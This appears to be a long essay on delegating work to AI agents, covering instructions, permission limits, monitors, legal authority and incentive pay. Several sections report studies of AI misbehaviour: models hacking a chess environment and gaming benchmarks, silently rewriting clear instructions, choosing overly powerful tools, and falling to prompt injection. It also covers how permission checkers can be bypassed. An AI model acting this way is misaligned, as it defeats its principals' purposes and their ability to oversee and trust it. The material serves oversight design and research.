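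Managers often give incomplete instructions and rely on subordinates to interpret them. Chester Barnard, a telephone executive, argued in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the recipient accepts it. He thought people accept an order when they understand it, can carry it out, and believe it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. He called the range of orders that a subordinate will follow without question or refusal the "zone of indifference".

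This reluctance is useful to the person giving the orders. A human buyer told to send $50,000 to an unknown firm would ask whether the instruction was a mistake. If Tomašev and colleagues are right that an AI agent will carry out almost anything its safety filters allow, the company loses this check and has to write down the objections a buyer would have raised unprompted.

Peter Drucker's management by objectives, set out in *The Practice of Management* (1954), moves the manager's attention from methods to results. Manager and subordinate agree on objectives, the subordinate chooses how to reach them, and both review the results afterwards. This approach suits work the manager can't watch, but it also directs effort towards whatever the objectives measure. A buyer whose only objective is a 5% saving may reach it by buying lower-quality bolts.

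In mission command, which grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian military practice, the order also explains why the commander wants the result. It sets some limits and leaves the method to the officer on the spot. Suppose a commander wants a bridge held until noon so that a convoy can cross, but the convoy crosses elsewhere at ten. An officer who knows the purpose can leave, while one who knows only the order will go on defending a useless bridge. A stated purpose helps the agent recognise when an instruction no longer applies, which a longer list of instructions may not do.

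Armies that use mission command often ask subordinates to explain the plan back before starting, so that any misreading comes out while it is still easy to correct. A company can ask the same of an AI agent. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code often reject its plans, so people evidently find a lot to change when they read them. But officers also share years of training with their commanders, which helps them guess what a short order means. An AI agent may know a lot about purchasing in general but nothing about why the company distrusts a particular supplier.

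### Conditions a machine can check

In formal methods, engineers remove ambiguity by stating requirements as logic. Tony Hoare introduced one of the standard forms in 1969. It consists of a precondition, which must hold before an action, and a postcondition, which must hold after it. For the purchase of bolts, the company could write:

{stock < 200} place order {200 ≤ stock + on order ≤ 400}

If stock is 150 and nothing is on order, the agent can meet this condition by ordering anything from 50 to 250 bolts. Without the upper limit, an order for 50,000 would also pass. The condition covers only bolts, so the agent could meet it by cancelling an order for washers and spending the money on bolts. Engineers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of stating everything that should stay the same.

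A purchasing agent runs for months, and some requirements concern the whole of that time. Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 that engineers state such requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time. G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". Two rules for the agent might be:

- G(order above $5,000 → manager has approved it)
- G(stock below 200 → F order placed)

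The first rule is a safety property, and a single unapproved order shows that the agent has broken it. The second is a liveness property, and no finite record can show that the agent has broken it, because the order might still come tomorrow. In practice the company would add a deadline, such as 24 hours. The company needs both kinds of rules, since an agent that never orders anything satisfies every rule about what it must not do.

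An assume-guarantee contract also states the conditions under which the agent must keep its guarantee. For example, the agent might guarantee that the stockroom will never hold more than 410 bolts, provided the recorded stock is correct to within 10. If the record is wrong by 100 and the stockroom overflows, the agent has not broken the contract, and the company knows to look for the fault in the stock records. When engineers connect several components, they have to show that each one's assumptions follow from what the others guarantee.

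Specifications like these let engineers prove facts about a program before it runs or enforce limits while an agent is running, but they cannot show that the company asked for the right thing. Someone has to turn "reasonable price" into a number, and automated checks will apply that number even if it was badly chosen.

### The normative agenda

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the philosophers Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose a form of instruction between a list of rules and a statement of purpose, which they call a normative agenda. It is a written, revisable account of the conditions under which a principal delegates, including the values and commitments the agent should weigh when no rule settles a case.

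Baum and colleagues build on three traditions. The engineer Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control divides the work of overseeing an automated process into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning for next time. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, so the supervisor shifts effort to the work before and after the machine runs. Drucker's account of delegation also places goals and constraints beforehand and assessment afterwards. Baum and colleagues take the tools of authorised actions, reports and constraints from principal–agent theory, but they reject its assumption that the agent pursues its own interests. They assume instead that an AI agent may have tendencies that differ from what the principal wants, or that develop over time.

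None of these traditions deals with an agent that has never worked in an organisation. A new employee learns what matters from colleagues, and a manager can ask whether she understands why a rule exists. Baum and colleagues argue that neither works reliably for an AI agent, so the principal has to write down what an employee would have picked up on the job.

In their view, the most important things to write down are what philosophers call distal reasons. These are broader plans or values, such as getting home safely rather than quickly, whereas a proximal reason bears on one action, such as braking for a pedestrian. A self-driving car could respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction and still drive in a way that defeats the passenger's plan for the trip.

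The main example is an AI secretary that handles the correspondence of a research-group leader. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting for her, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked their slots. Suppose that in one month the agent declines 24 of 40 requests from students and 32 of 160 from everyone else. Students are then three times as likely to be turned away. The group leader regards mentoring as central to her job and would never have agreed to this, but she couldn't have seen the problem from any single refusal. The agent might also have a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, and still end up circulating confidential work widely.

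An agenda contains four kinds of content. For the secretary they might look like this:

- **Purposes:** keep correspondence moving, and put students' supervision ahead of publicity.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** decline or schedule meetings, but do not send unpublished work outside the group.
- **Considerations:** students depend on regular supervision and often ask late.
- **Escalation triggers:** ask before declining the same student twice in a month.

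The considerations differ from rules because new facts can defeat them. The secretary may normally decline unsolicited requests from the media, but not when the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues doubt that a more detailed rule could list every such exception in advance.

They expect the first draft of an agenda to be wrong in places, and propose a repeating cycle. The principal specifies the agenda, the agent works under it, and the principal inspects what happened and revises the agenda. Inspection can reveal commitments she had never stated, such as the priority of students, and cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations she had not ranked. It also gives the people affected a chance to object. The principal should review each stretch of work after it ends, and also look for patterns over a longer period.

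The cycle works only if the principal checks the record for the right pattern. If she sorts the refusals by time of day, she will see nothing wrong, because the pattern appears only when she sorts them by who asked. By the time she looks, the students have also lost a month of supervision. Baum and colleagues hold a principal strictly answerable for harm even when she is not at fault, so they do not excuse her for this. They add that a principal should put off using a high-risk system if its conduct can't be inspected and corrected in this way.

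Their claim that AI agents lack an employee's background knowledge is partly overstated. Riedl and Desai point out that language models learn from large amounts of text describing everyday tasks, so they can often explain how to carry one out. But Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues in which models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to spot the morally relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. A purchasing agent may therefore know that companies should keep their promises, yet miss the line in an old email where its own company promised a supplier first refusal.

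### One instruction in five forms

The purchasing company could rewrite its sentence about the stockroom in any of these ways.

| Approach | Instruction | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Buy at list price from the twelve approved suppliers. The purchasing manager decides anything these terms do not cover. | The agent has to recognise that a case is not covered. |
| Law | Buy what a reasonable buyer would understand this business to need. | Nobody settles what was reasonable until there is a dispute. |
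| Management | Production must never stop for lack of parts. Spend up to $400,000 a month and use any supplier you think sound. | The agent and the company may have different ideas of "sound". |
| Formal methods | When stock of a part falls below 200, bring stock plus orders to between 200 and 400 within 24 hours. Never place an order above $5,000. | It does not mention quality, fair prices or whether the supplier is genuine. |
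| Philosophy | Keep production running. Use approved suppliers. Weigh price against long-standing relationships. Ask before paying in advance. | The company learns what it left out only when it inspects the orders. |

The differences show up when the only supplier with stock wants cash in advance. Under the economic version, the manager should decide, but an agent that sees an approved supplier and a list price may conclude that the terms already cover the case. The legal version gives the agent a sensible standard but no clear answer, because a reasonable buyer might pay a small deposit to a familiar firm and refuse to send a large sum to a stranger. Under the management version, the agent will probably pay, because production would otherwise stop.

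The formal version permits payment to a fraudulent supplier. An order counts towards the 200 as soon as the agent places it, even if no bolts arrive. The agenda gives the best result, but only because the company happened to think of advance payment. If the supplier had asked for a three-year exclusive contract instead, the agent would have had to reason from the other considerations.

A company can combine these forms by explaining the purpose, setting formal rules for the few limits that a machine can check, and naming the person who decides everything else. The company still relies on the agent to notice when it has reached a case that the instructions did not foresee.

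### Specification gaming

Specification gaming occurs when an agent satisfies the wording of its instructions while defeating their purpose. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Palisade told AI models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

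Those models are now old, but the behaviour has not disappeared. *Sol loves to cheat* (jumploops, 2026) describes a developer's system of agents that scored 94% on Terminal Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The developer then discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had started to cheat. One developer's experience does not show how common this is.

Ward points out that nothing malfunctioned in the chess experiment, because the models pursued the objective they had. The law's test of a reasonable reading helps to explain why what they did still looks like cheating. Hardly anyone who asks for a win at chess wants a false board position. The same act would be good work rather than gaming if the person had hired a security tester to find any way of defeating the program.

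Gaming is harder to detect than an ordinary mistake because the result passes the check. Suppose the purchasing company judges the agent by the stock level in its database. The agent can raise that number by buying bolts or by editing the record. If it is told to keep stock above the reorder level, it can also lower the reorder level from 200 to 50. Proving that the agent meets the specification would not reveal the gaming, because the agent does meet the specification.

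The signs tend to lie outside the measure. The database may show full shelves on a day when the assembly line stops for lack of bolts. An agent may suddenly succeed at something it had kept failing, or change a file the task gave it no reason to touch. Results may also cluster just inside a limit. If the company used to place three orders a month between $4,500 and $5,000 and places forty after introducing the $5,000 limit, the agent is probably splitting large purchases to avoid approval. The company could add a rule against splitting orders, but it would be wise to compare the agent's results with something it can't alter, such as a person's count of the shelves.

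Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by replacing a clear instruction with their own judgement of what is better. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave each of 15 models 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often the model weakened or altered the instructions without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. On legal tasks, the two Claude models averaged 70.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of their changes, the model admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

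Each model attempted each task only once, and people can disagree about whether an edit weakens a document. Even so, the gap between models is too large to attribute to chance. It also complicates the idea that AI agents accept almost any order. A human subordinate who disagrees usually says so, which gives the manager a chance to reconsider. A model that quietly rewrites the payment terms leaves the company believing that its instructions were clear and that the agent followed them.

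### How OpenAI handles cases the instructions do not cover

Several AI developers now publish model specs, which describe how they want their models to behave. Writing one poses the same problem as writing a purchasing instruction, on a much larger scale. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write them and identified eight open problems.

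OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions do not address a situation. The revised document warns against both failures described above. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model which follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases people did not anticipate, and that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's control.

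OpenAI says the model should help people reconsider without deciding for them. If a user asks it to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has already made. Mowshowitz summarises the guidance this way: the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, cover more than one reading where possible, and check with the person when they might not endorse the request on reflection. The model also may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.

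A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec deals with evidence about what people want, such as earlier conversations and stored memories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference, and that a preference it has inferred must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent with a standing instruction to pay bills asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. The instruction literally covers that payment, but the user probably was not thinking of a changed account when giving it.

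OpenAI also has guidance for side effects, which instructions often leave out. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written about the previous version, lists considerations that the model should balance against finishing the task quickly, including avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the objective, and avoiding unpleasant surprises. In the October version, users can explicitly override the principle about controlling side effects, but not a separate rule that the model must treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test.

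OpenAI argues that even a sufficiently intelligent model needs more than a short instruction to be helpful and safe, because intelligence does not settle which trade-offs to make when people's values differ, and because written rules let people see and dispute the trade-offs the company has chosen. It compares its Model Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to interpret it. Worked examples in the document provide some of that interpretation. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because several considerations point to the same answer, so they don't show what the model should do when those considerations conflict.

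OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admits its models do not yet fully follow it. In AlShikh's tests, published about a month after the revision, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol silently changed clear instructions in 12.4% of tasks, which gives a rough idea of how far the models fall short.

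## Limiting what the agent is able to do

Instructions protect the purchasing company only if the agent follows them. If the company sets its payment system to refuse any order above $5,000, it no longer relies on the agent to stay within that limit. But the system will also refuse a $6,000 order that the company would have wanted, so the company has to decide how high to set the limit.

### How much choice to leave

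In 1977, the economist Bengt Holmström posed a problem in which a principal chooses a set of permitted actions, and an agent who knows more but has different preferences picks one of them. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a version in which the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what the agent does, so the principal can control the agent only by choosing which actions to permit.

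The standard example puts the stock problem from Dessein's argument on a scale from 0 to 1. The right action, θ, is equally likely to be any value on that scale, and only the agent knows it. The agent prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. If the agent takes action y, the principal loses (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. If stock ranges from 0 to 100 units, b = 0.2 means that the agent always wants 20 units too many.

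Suppose the company forbids any action above a cap c. There are two cases:

- If θ is below c − b, the agent takes its preferred action, θ + b, and the company loses b².
- If θ is above c − b, the agent takes the highest permitted action, c, and the company loses (c − θ)².

Averaging over all values of θ gives the expected loss

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The loss is smallest where its derivative, b² − (1 − c)², equals zero, which gives c = 1 − b. The expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3. Both results hold for b up to 1/2. With a larger bias, the company does best to order 50 units every time.

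For b = 0.2, the company should allow any order up to 80 units. Its expected loss is then 0.029, compared with 0.040 if the agent has full discretion and 0.083 if it has none. The cap takes effect whenever the company needs more than 60 units. Needs between 60 and 100 average 80, so the cap equals the order the company would choose if it knew only that it needed more than 60. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a wider class of preferences and distributions.

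A cap can make delegation worthwhile when full discretion would not. At b = 0.3, full discretion leads to a loss of 0.090, which is worse than no discretion, but a cap of 70 units reduces the loss to 0.054. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano showed in 1991 that no other fixed rule does better than the cap in this example. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) extended the result to rules that involve chance.

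The best rule depends on how the company's needs vary. An example in *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) can easily be adapted to ordering stock. Suppose the company is equally likely to need 40 or 90 units, and the agent always wants 10 more than the company needs. If the company permits only orders of 40 or 90, the agent will choose 40 when it wants 50 and 90 when it wants 100, so the company loses nothing. A cap can't do as well, because one high enough to allow 90 also lets the agent order 50 when the company needs 40. Courts use a similar rule. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) points out that a jury unsure about murder is not allowed to compromise on manslaughter if it believes no manslaughter took place.

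Jia proves that a company that knows only its average need gets the best guarantee by drawing the cap at random and announcing it before the agent chooses. Every fixed cap does badly under some pattern of needs, and randomising spreads that risk. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) also arrives at limits with random boundaries. Jia acknowledges that lotteries over legal limits are uncommon, and a manager would struggle to defend one to a supplier. The more modest practical lesson is that a limit that works well in one department may work badly in another.

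Above all, the model assumes that the agent cannot exceed the limit, and enforcing that limit is an engineering problem. If the agent can bypass it and order 95 units, the expected loss returns to 0.040.

### Least privilege

Engineers usually start by giving each program and user no access, then add only the permissions their work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called this the principle of least privilege. In their airline example, a reservation clerk can book and cancel seats but cannot print the passenger list, so police who want the list have to ask the right level of management. The limit also prevents the clerk from releasing the list by mistake.

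Two of their other principles make this one workable. The first is to refuse by default and list what is permitted. Someone who leaves a proper action off that list will soon hear complaints, but may never notice a dangerous action missing from a list of prohibitions. The second is to check every access. A company that checks orders placed through its website but not orders sent by email has not limited what its agent can order.

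*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to AI agents at several levels. The purchasing agent might see the ordering tool but not the payroll tool, and be allowed to use the ordering tool only at a step that calls for an order. The system can restrict the supplier and the amount, and it can return a supplier's prices without its bank details. It can also restrict what the agent passes on to other agents. Developers are tempted to grant broad access at the start because an agent's usefulness depends on adapting its methods to what it finds.

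Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, call the set of actions approved in advance a delegation envelope. In their example, a travel agent may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it needs approval to change an international trip. They also show that steps acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. For example, a firm may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same one. Similarly, the purchasing company needs to limit the monthly total as well as each order, because 1,000 orders of $5,000 in a month would cost it $5 million.

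### The confused deputy

A program can do harm with permissions it properly holds. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write files in its own directory so it could record usage statistics. Users could also specify a file to receive debugging output. One user specified the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

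Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user and had no way to indicate which it was using. Programming the compiler to reject the billing file's name would have protected only that file. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and prove that the holder may use it. The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write debugging output to it.

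An AI agent is in much the same position when it reads text from strangers while holding its principal's permissions. In an attack called prompt injection, a supplier could add a line to a quote telling the purchasing agent to send all future payments to a new account. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, each with five planted attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went and 79.05% against agents that planned first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these rates do not show how often an ordinary agent will be hijacked.

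Capabilities would reduce the damage from such an attack. If the agent's only ticket is for paying one supplier's known account, no text in a quote can redirect the money. The text could still persuade the agent to accept that supplier's inflated price, because the ticket allows the agent to buy from that supplier for any reason.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some limits depend on what the agent has already done. The company may want its agent to read confidential contracts and to email suppliers, but never to email a supplier after reading a contract. A runtime monitor, which checks each step before the agent takes it, can enforce this rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor for almost the same case. It starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" when the program opens a file, and halts the program if it then tries to send a message.

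Schneider proved that a monitor which can only halt a program enforces safety properties, the rules whose violation shows up in a finite record, and no others. The proof rests on what the monitor knows:

- It sees one run of the program, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
- It cannot see the future. When it halts a run, it also rules out every way the run could have continued, so the rule must be one that no later step could put right.
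- It has to act at some particular moment, so every forbidden run must become recognisably forbidden after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. The rule that low stock must eventually lead to an order is a liveness property. It fails the third condition, and halting the agent would only guarantee that it never orders. In Schneider's example, once a seller has taken payment, a monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

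Adding a 24-hour deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent is halted. Schneider notes that the monitor could enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, since it can prevent the next step.

Secrecy rules fail the first condition. Suppose the agent's orders must reveal nothing about the company's confidential budget. An order for 80 units reveals something if the agent would have ordered a different amount under a different budget, and no single run shows what it would have ordered. The company can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the agent see the budget, but then the agent can't use the figure for legitimate purposes either.

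More powerful monitors can enforce more rules. For example, if every change to the stock record must eventually have a matching order, a monitor that can hold actions back could delay the change until the agent places the order, and then release both. Researchers have also built shields for agents that learn by trial and error. A shield uses a model of the environment to remove actions that could make a later violation unavoidable. It might block an order for bolts because the stockroom, which has space today, will be full when they arrive. If the model has the wrong delivery time, the shield will block the wrong orders.

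All these mechanisms must detect every relevant action, be able to control the agent, and be protected from tampering by the agent. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and that a rule against sending works only if whoever wrote it has found them all. A purchasing agent could reach a supplier by email, through a web form or in a shared document. If it can also write and run its own code, nobody can list every route, so the company does better to cut off the agent's network connection.

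### Tests on AI agents

A company would need fewer hard limits if its agent chose the narrowest sufficient permission on its own. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this, using 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. The agent could complete each task with any of six tools, three narrow and three more powerful. For example, it could answer a question about a calendar by reading the calendar or by using a tool with access to the whole workspace, including email. The narrow tools sometimes failed temporarily, with errors such as a lost connection.

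Six of the 11 models used a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Tool failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Yang and colleagues count all of these choices as errors because another narrow tool was still available. A person might reasonably try something different after two failures, so some of the later choices look more like impatience than recklessness. Even so, an agent that behaves well in a trial where its tools work may choose more powerful ones when they fail.

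Training can make an agent less likely to exceed its authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, scoring it on whether it finished the task and whether it used more authority than the task required. On 500 new tasks, the share it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and events in which it exceeded its authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. At that rate, an agent that takes thousands of actions would still exceed its authority dozens of times. These figures also come from one selected training run. Tu and Tu treat such restraint as a supplement to permission checks and a sandbox (a sealed-off environment in which the agent works).

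Written prohibitions have the same weakness. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared a file of rules for coding agents with a gate that enforces the limits. In one case, an agent working under the rules file still attempted a forbidden use, and only the gate stopped it.

Many gates are now AI models, because no simple rule can determine whether deleting a particular file is part of the job. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 372 cases each and examined the checkers, the models that approve the agents' actions. It reports that the checks improve when the scope of the user's permission is explicit. In Claude Code and Qwen Code, the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the results that tools return. This keeps an attacker's planted text away from the checker,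 but it hides facts that could show why an action is wrong. Codex's checker reads shortened tool results.

A checking model has to judge what the user wanted, and its judgement can depend on where the instruction appears. *Ajar* (2026) tested Claude Code's Auto mode, the automated check that replaced most approval prompts. Auto mode blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the environment the user has declared. But it allowed every action the experimenters tried when the instruction was in the user's message. This is often right, since users may delete their own files, but it means the check gives little protection against a careless user or someone who can write in the user's name.

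*Ajar* also criticises the usual measure of such defences, the attack success rate, because it records only whether the attacker's particular action went through. A gate may stop one fraudulent payment and still permit a hundred similar ones. The rate ignores harmless actions the gate blocks, so a gate that refused everything would get a perfect score. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) therefore also runs tasks with no attack and counts how many the defence flags or blocks.

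Limits become unreliable when they depend on what an agent reports about itself. Suppose an agent may act alone if it reports at least 90% confidence, and its true chance of success is 80%. Under the Brier score, which is commonly used to reward honest forecasts, reporting 90% instead of 80% worsens the agent's average score by only 0.1² = 0.01 points. If its training also rewards acting alone by more than that, the agent does better by exaggerating. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that this conflict between honest reporting and gaining approval arises whenever the chance of approval depends on the reported confidence and the agent gains from approval. The purchasing company can avoid it by basing the limit on the size of the order, which the payment system can read directly.

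### Why a forbidden order can still bind the company

In law, limits on an agent's authority also restrict what the agent can do for a principal. But a limit that the principal sets privately may not protect it from outsiders. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent can bind a principal if an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did, not just from the agent's own claim.

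Suppose the company's human buyer has ordered up to $20,000 of steel at a time for ten years. In January the company lowers his limit to $5,000 but does not tell the suppliers. If he then orders $7,000 of steel from a regular supplier, the company will normally have to pay, even though it had forbidden the order. The rule puts the loss on the party that could have prevented it more easily. The company could have sent its suppliers a short notice, but the suppliers could not see its internal rules.

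In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), an English company's board had let one director act as managing director without appointing him. He hired architects, and the Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay them. An older case, *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893), went further. The owners of a beerhouse had forbidden its manager to buy cigars, but he bought some on credit. The court made the owners pay, even though the seller had not known they existed. Apparent authority cannot explain that result, because the seller had not relied on anything the owners did, and lawyers have criticised the decision ever since.

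Courts may be able to reach similar results without deciding whether software can legally be an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets parties form contracts through automated systems even if no person reviews the transaction. If the purchasing company's AI agent has placed orders through the same account for months, a supplier has good reason to treat the next order as genuine.

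The company can therefore forbid a $7,000 order in three ways that have very different effects:

| The order is | What the company does | What happens to a $7,000 order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Gives the agent no means of placing it | The supplier never receives an order | The agent may have a route that nobody blocked |
| Void | Tells suppliers that orders above $5,000 need a manager's signature | The supplier receives it, but the company does not have to pay | The company may still face a dispute or run out of steel |
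| Punishable | Threatens to dismiss a buyer who places it | The order stands and the company pays | The threat needs detection and an agent with something to lose |

The economists' cap works only if forbidden actions are impossible, and a company can easily believe it has made them impossible when it hasn't. If its payment system blocks the $7,000 payment but its agent can still email the supplier, the agent may create a valid contract that the system won't pay. The company should block the email as well as the payment, or tell suppliers about the limit.

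Making an act void protects the principal by shifting the loss to someone else. English law once treated contracts outside a company's stated purposes as void, so the contractor in *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875) could not enforce an agreement to build a railway. Parliament later removed most of the rule to protect outsiders.

One advantage of punishment over a hard limit is that it allows justified exceptions. A human buyer can break the spending rule, spend $7,000 to keep the factory running, and explain himself afterwards. A payment system with a hard limit blocks the order whatever the reason, so the company needs someone who can lift the limit quickly.

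### When a limit is too tight or too loose

The delegation model gives a rough estimate of how much a badly placed limit increases the expected loss. With a bias of 20 units, the best cap is 80 and the expected loss is 0.029. A cap of 100 raises the loss to 0.035. A cap of 60 raises it to 0.040, the same as having no cap, because the savings on excess stock are offset by shortages whenever the company needs a lot. In this example, setting the cap 20 units too low raises the loss about twice as much as setting it 20 units too high.

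That result depends on losses growing smoothly with the size of the error. It does not apply to actions such as deleting the company's only customer database, where one mistake can do more harm than years of convenience are worth. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for stricter limits on irreversible tasks. The company can give the agent wide discretion over how many standard bolts to order while strictly limiting changes to a supplier's bank details.

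Tight limits can also give a human agent less reason to investigate, as the prospect of being overruled does in Aghion and Tirole's model. In Ball and Gao's model, the principal sometimes does better by removing the middle option than by lowering the cap. A buyer who may order 20 units or 80, but not a safe-looking 50, has more reason to find out how many the company needs.

An overly tight limit is usually easy to notice because refusals pile up, staff spend their time on exceptions, and deliveries arrive late. People may then remove the limit altogether, like the users who turned on automatic approval to escape hundreds of prompts. Even an accurate gate can cause this. Suppose 5 of the company's 1,000 monthly orders are improper, and a gate stops 95% of those but also refuses 2% of the proper ones. It will refuse about 25 orders a month, about 20 of them by mistake. A manager who sees four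 wrong refusals for every right one may start approving everything the gate stops.

A company that adjusts an agent's limits only in response to complaints will keep loosening them, because nobody complains about a limit that is too loose. An unused permission to change bank details, for example, looks harmless until an attacker finds it. The company has to look for excess access by comparing the permissions the agent holds with the ones it has used, and by attempting forbidden orders in a test account. A permission the agent has not used for six months may be unnecessary, but the company should check before removing it, because the agent may need it for a once-a-year emergency.

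## Rewards and duties that make the agent act for the principal

A $5,000 spending limit stops an agent from placing a $7,000 order, but it does not make the agent compare forty quotes instead of three. Within its limits, the agent still chooses how hard to look and whose interests to serve. Economists try to influence these choices through pay, and lawyers through duties. Both developed their methods for people, who want money and fear disgrace, so the methods may not work on software.

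### The smallest bonus that works

Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. Finding gold is worth $2,000 to the owner, and a failed search is worth $500. Hard work raises the chance of finding gold from 1/3 to 2/3 and costs the miner the equivalent of $10. He has no other job to go to, and his pay cannot be negative.

If the wage is fixed, the miner earns the same however hard he works, so he avoids the effort. The owner knows this and pays as little as possible, which in this model is nothing. Her expected payoff is then 1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000.

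Suppose she instead pays a bonus w whenever the miner finds gold. The miner can expect:

- 2w/3 − 10 if he works hard;
- w/3 if he does not.

The agent does at least as well by working hard when w/3 ≥ 10, so the smallest bonus w that gets him to work hard is $30. The owner can then expect 2/3 × (2,000 − 30) + 1/3 × 500 = $1,480. Rauba and colleagues set the bonus at $100, which also gets him to work hard but reduces the amount she can expect to about $1,433.

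The $30 bonus pays the miner $20 on average for effort that costs him $10. Economists call the extra $10 a rent. The owner could avoid it by paying him $20 for a find and fining him $10 for a failure. The gap between the two outcomes would still be $30, but his average pay would be only $10. But many workers have no savings to pay a fine with, and the model excludes fines. If she could see him working, she could pay $10 for hard work and expect $1,490.

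### Which results should affect pay

A bonus also exposes the miner to luck, and a miner who dislikes risk will want extra pay in return. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström showed that pay should depend on a measure, despite this cost, if, and only if, the measure adds information about the agent's effort beyond what the other measures give. This is called the informativeness principle.

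With two levels of effort and an owner who does not mind risk, the best pay s for any set of observations satisfies

1/u′(s) = λ + μ(1 − p_L/p_H).

Here u′(s) is the value to the agent of one more dollar, and λ and μ are positive constants. An observation has probability p_H if the agent works hard and p_L if he does not. Pay is highest for the observations that are least likely from an idle agent relative to a hard-working one. A new measure belongs in the contract only if it changes the ratio p_L/p_H.

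The same reasoning reduces the miner's rent. Suppose a log shows the drill running all night 90% of the time when the miner works hard and 30% when he does not, and the log is otherwise unrelated to whether he finds gold. If the owner pays a bonus only when the log shows the drill ran all night and the miner finds gold, the miner earns it 60% of the time by working and 10% by idling. A $20 bonus is now enough to make him work. His average pay falls to $12 and his rent to $2.

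A measure can be useful even if the agent does not control it. A buyer whose bonus depends on a low annual steel bill will earn the bonus whenever the market price falls. The market price alone does not measure his effort, but comparing the steel bill with that price removes much of the luck from his bonus.

### When a reward draws effort away

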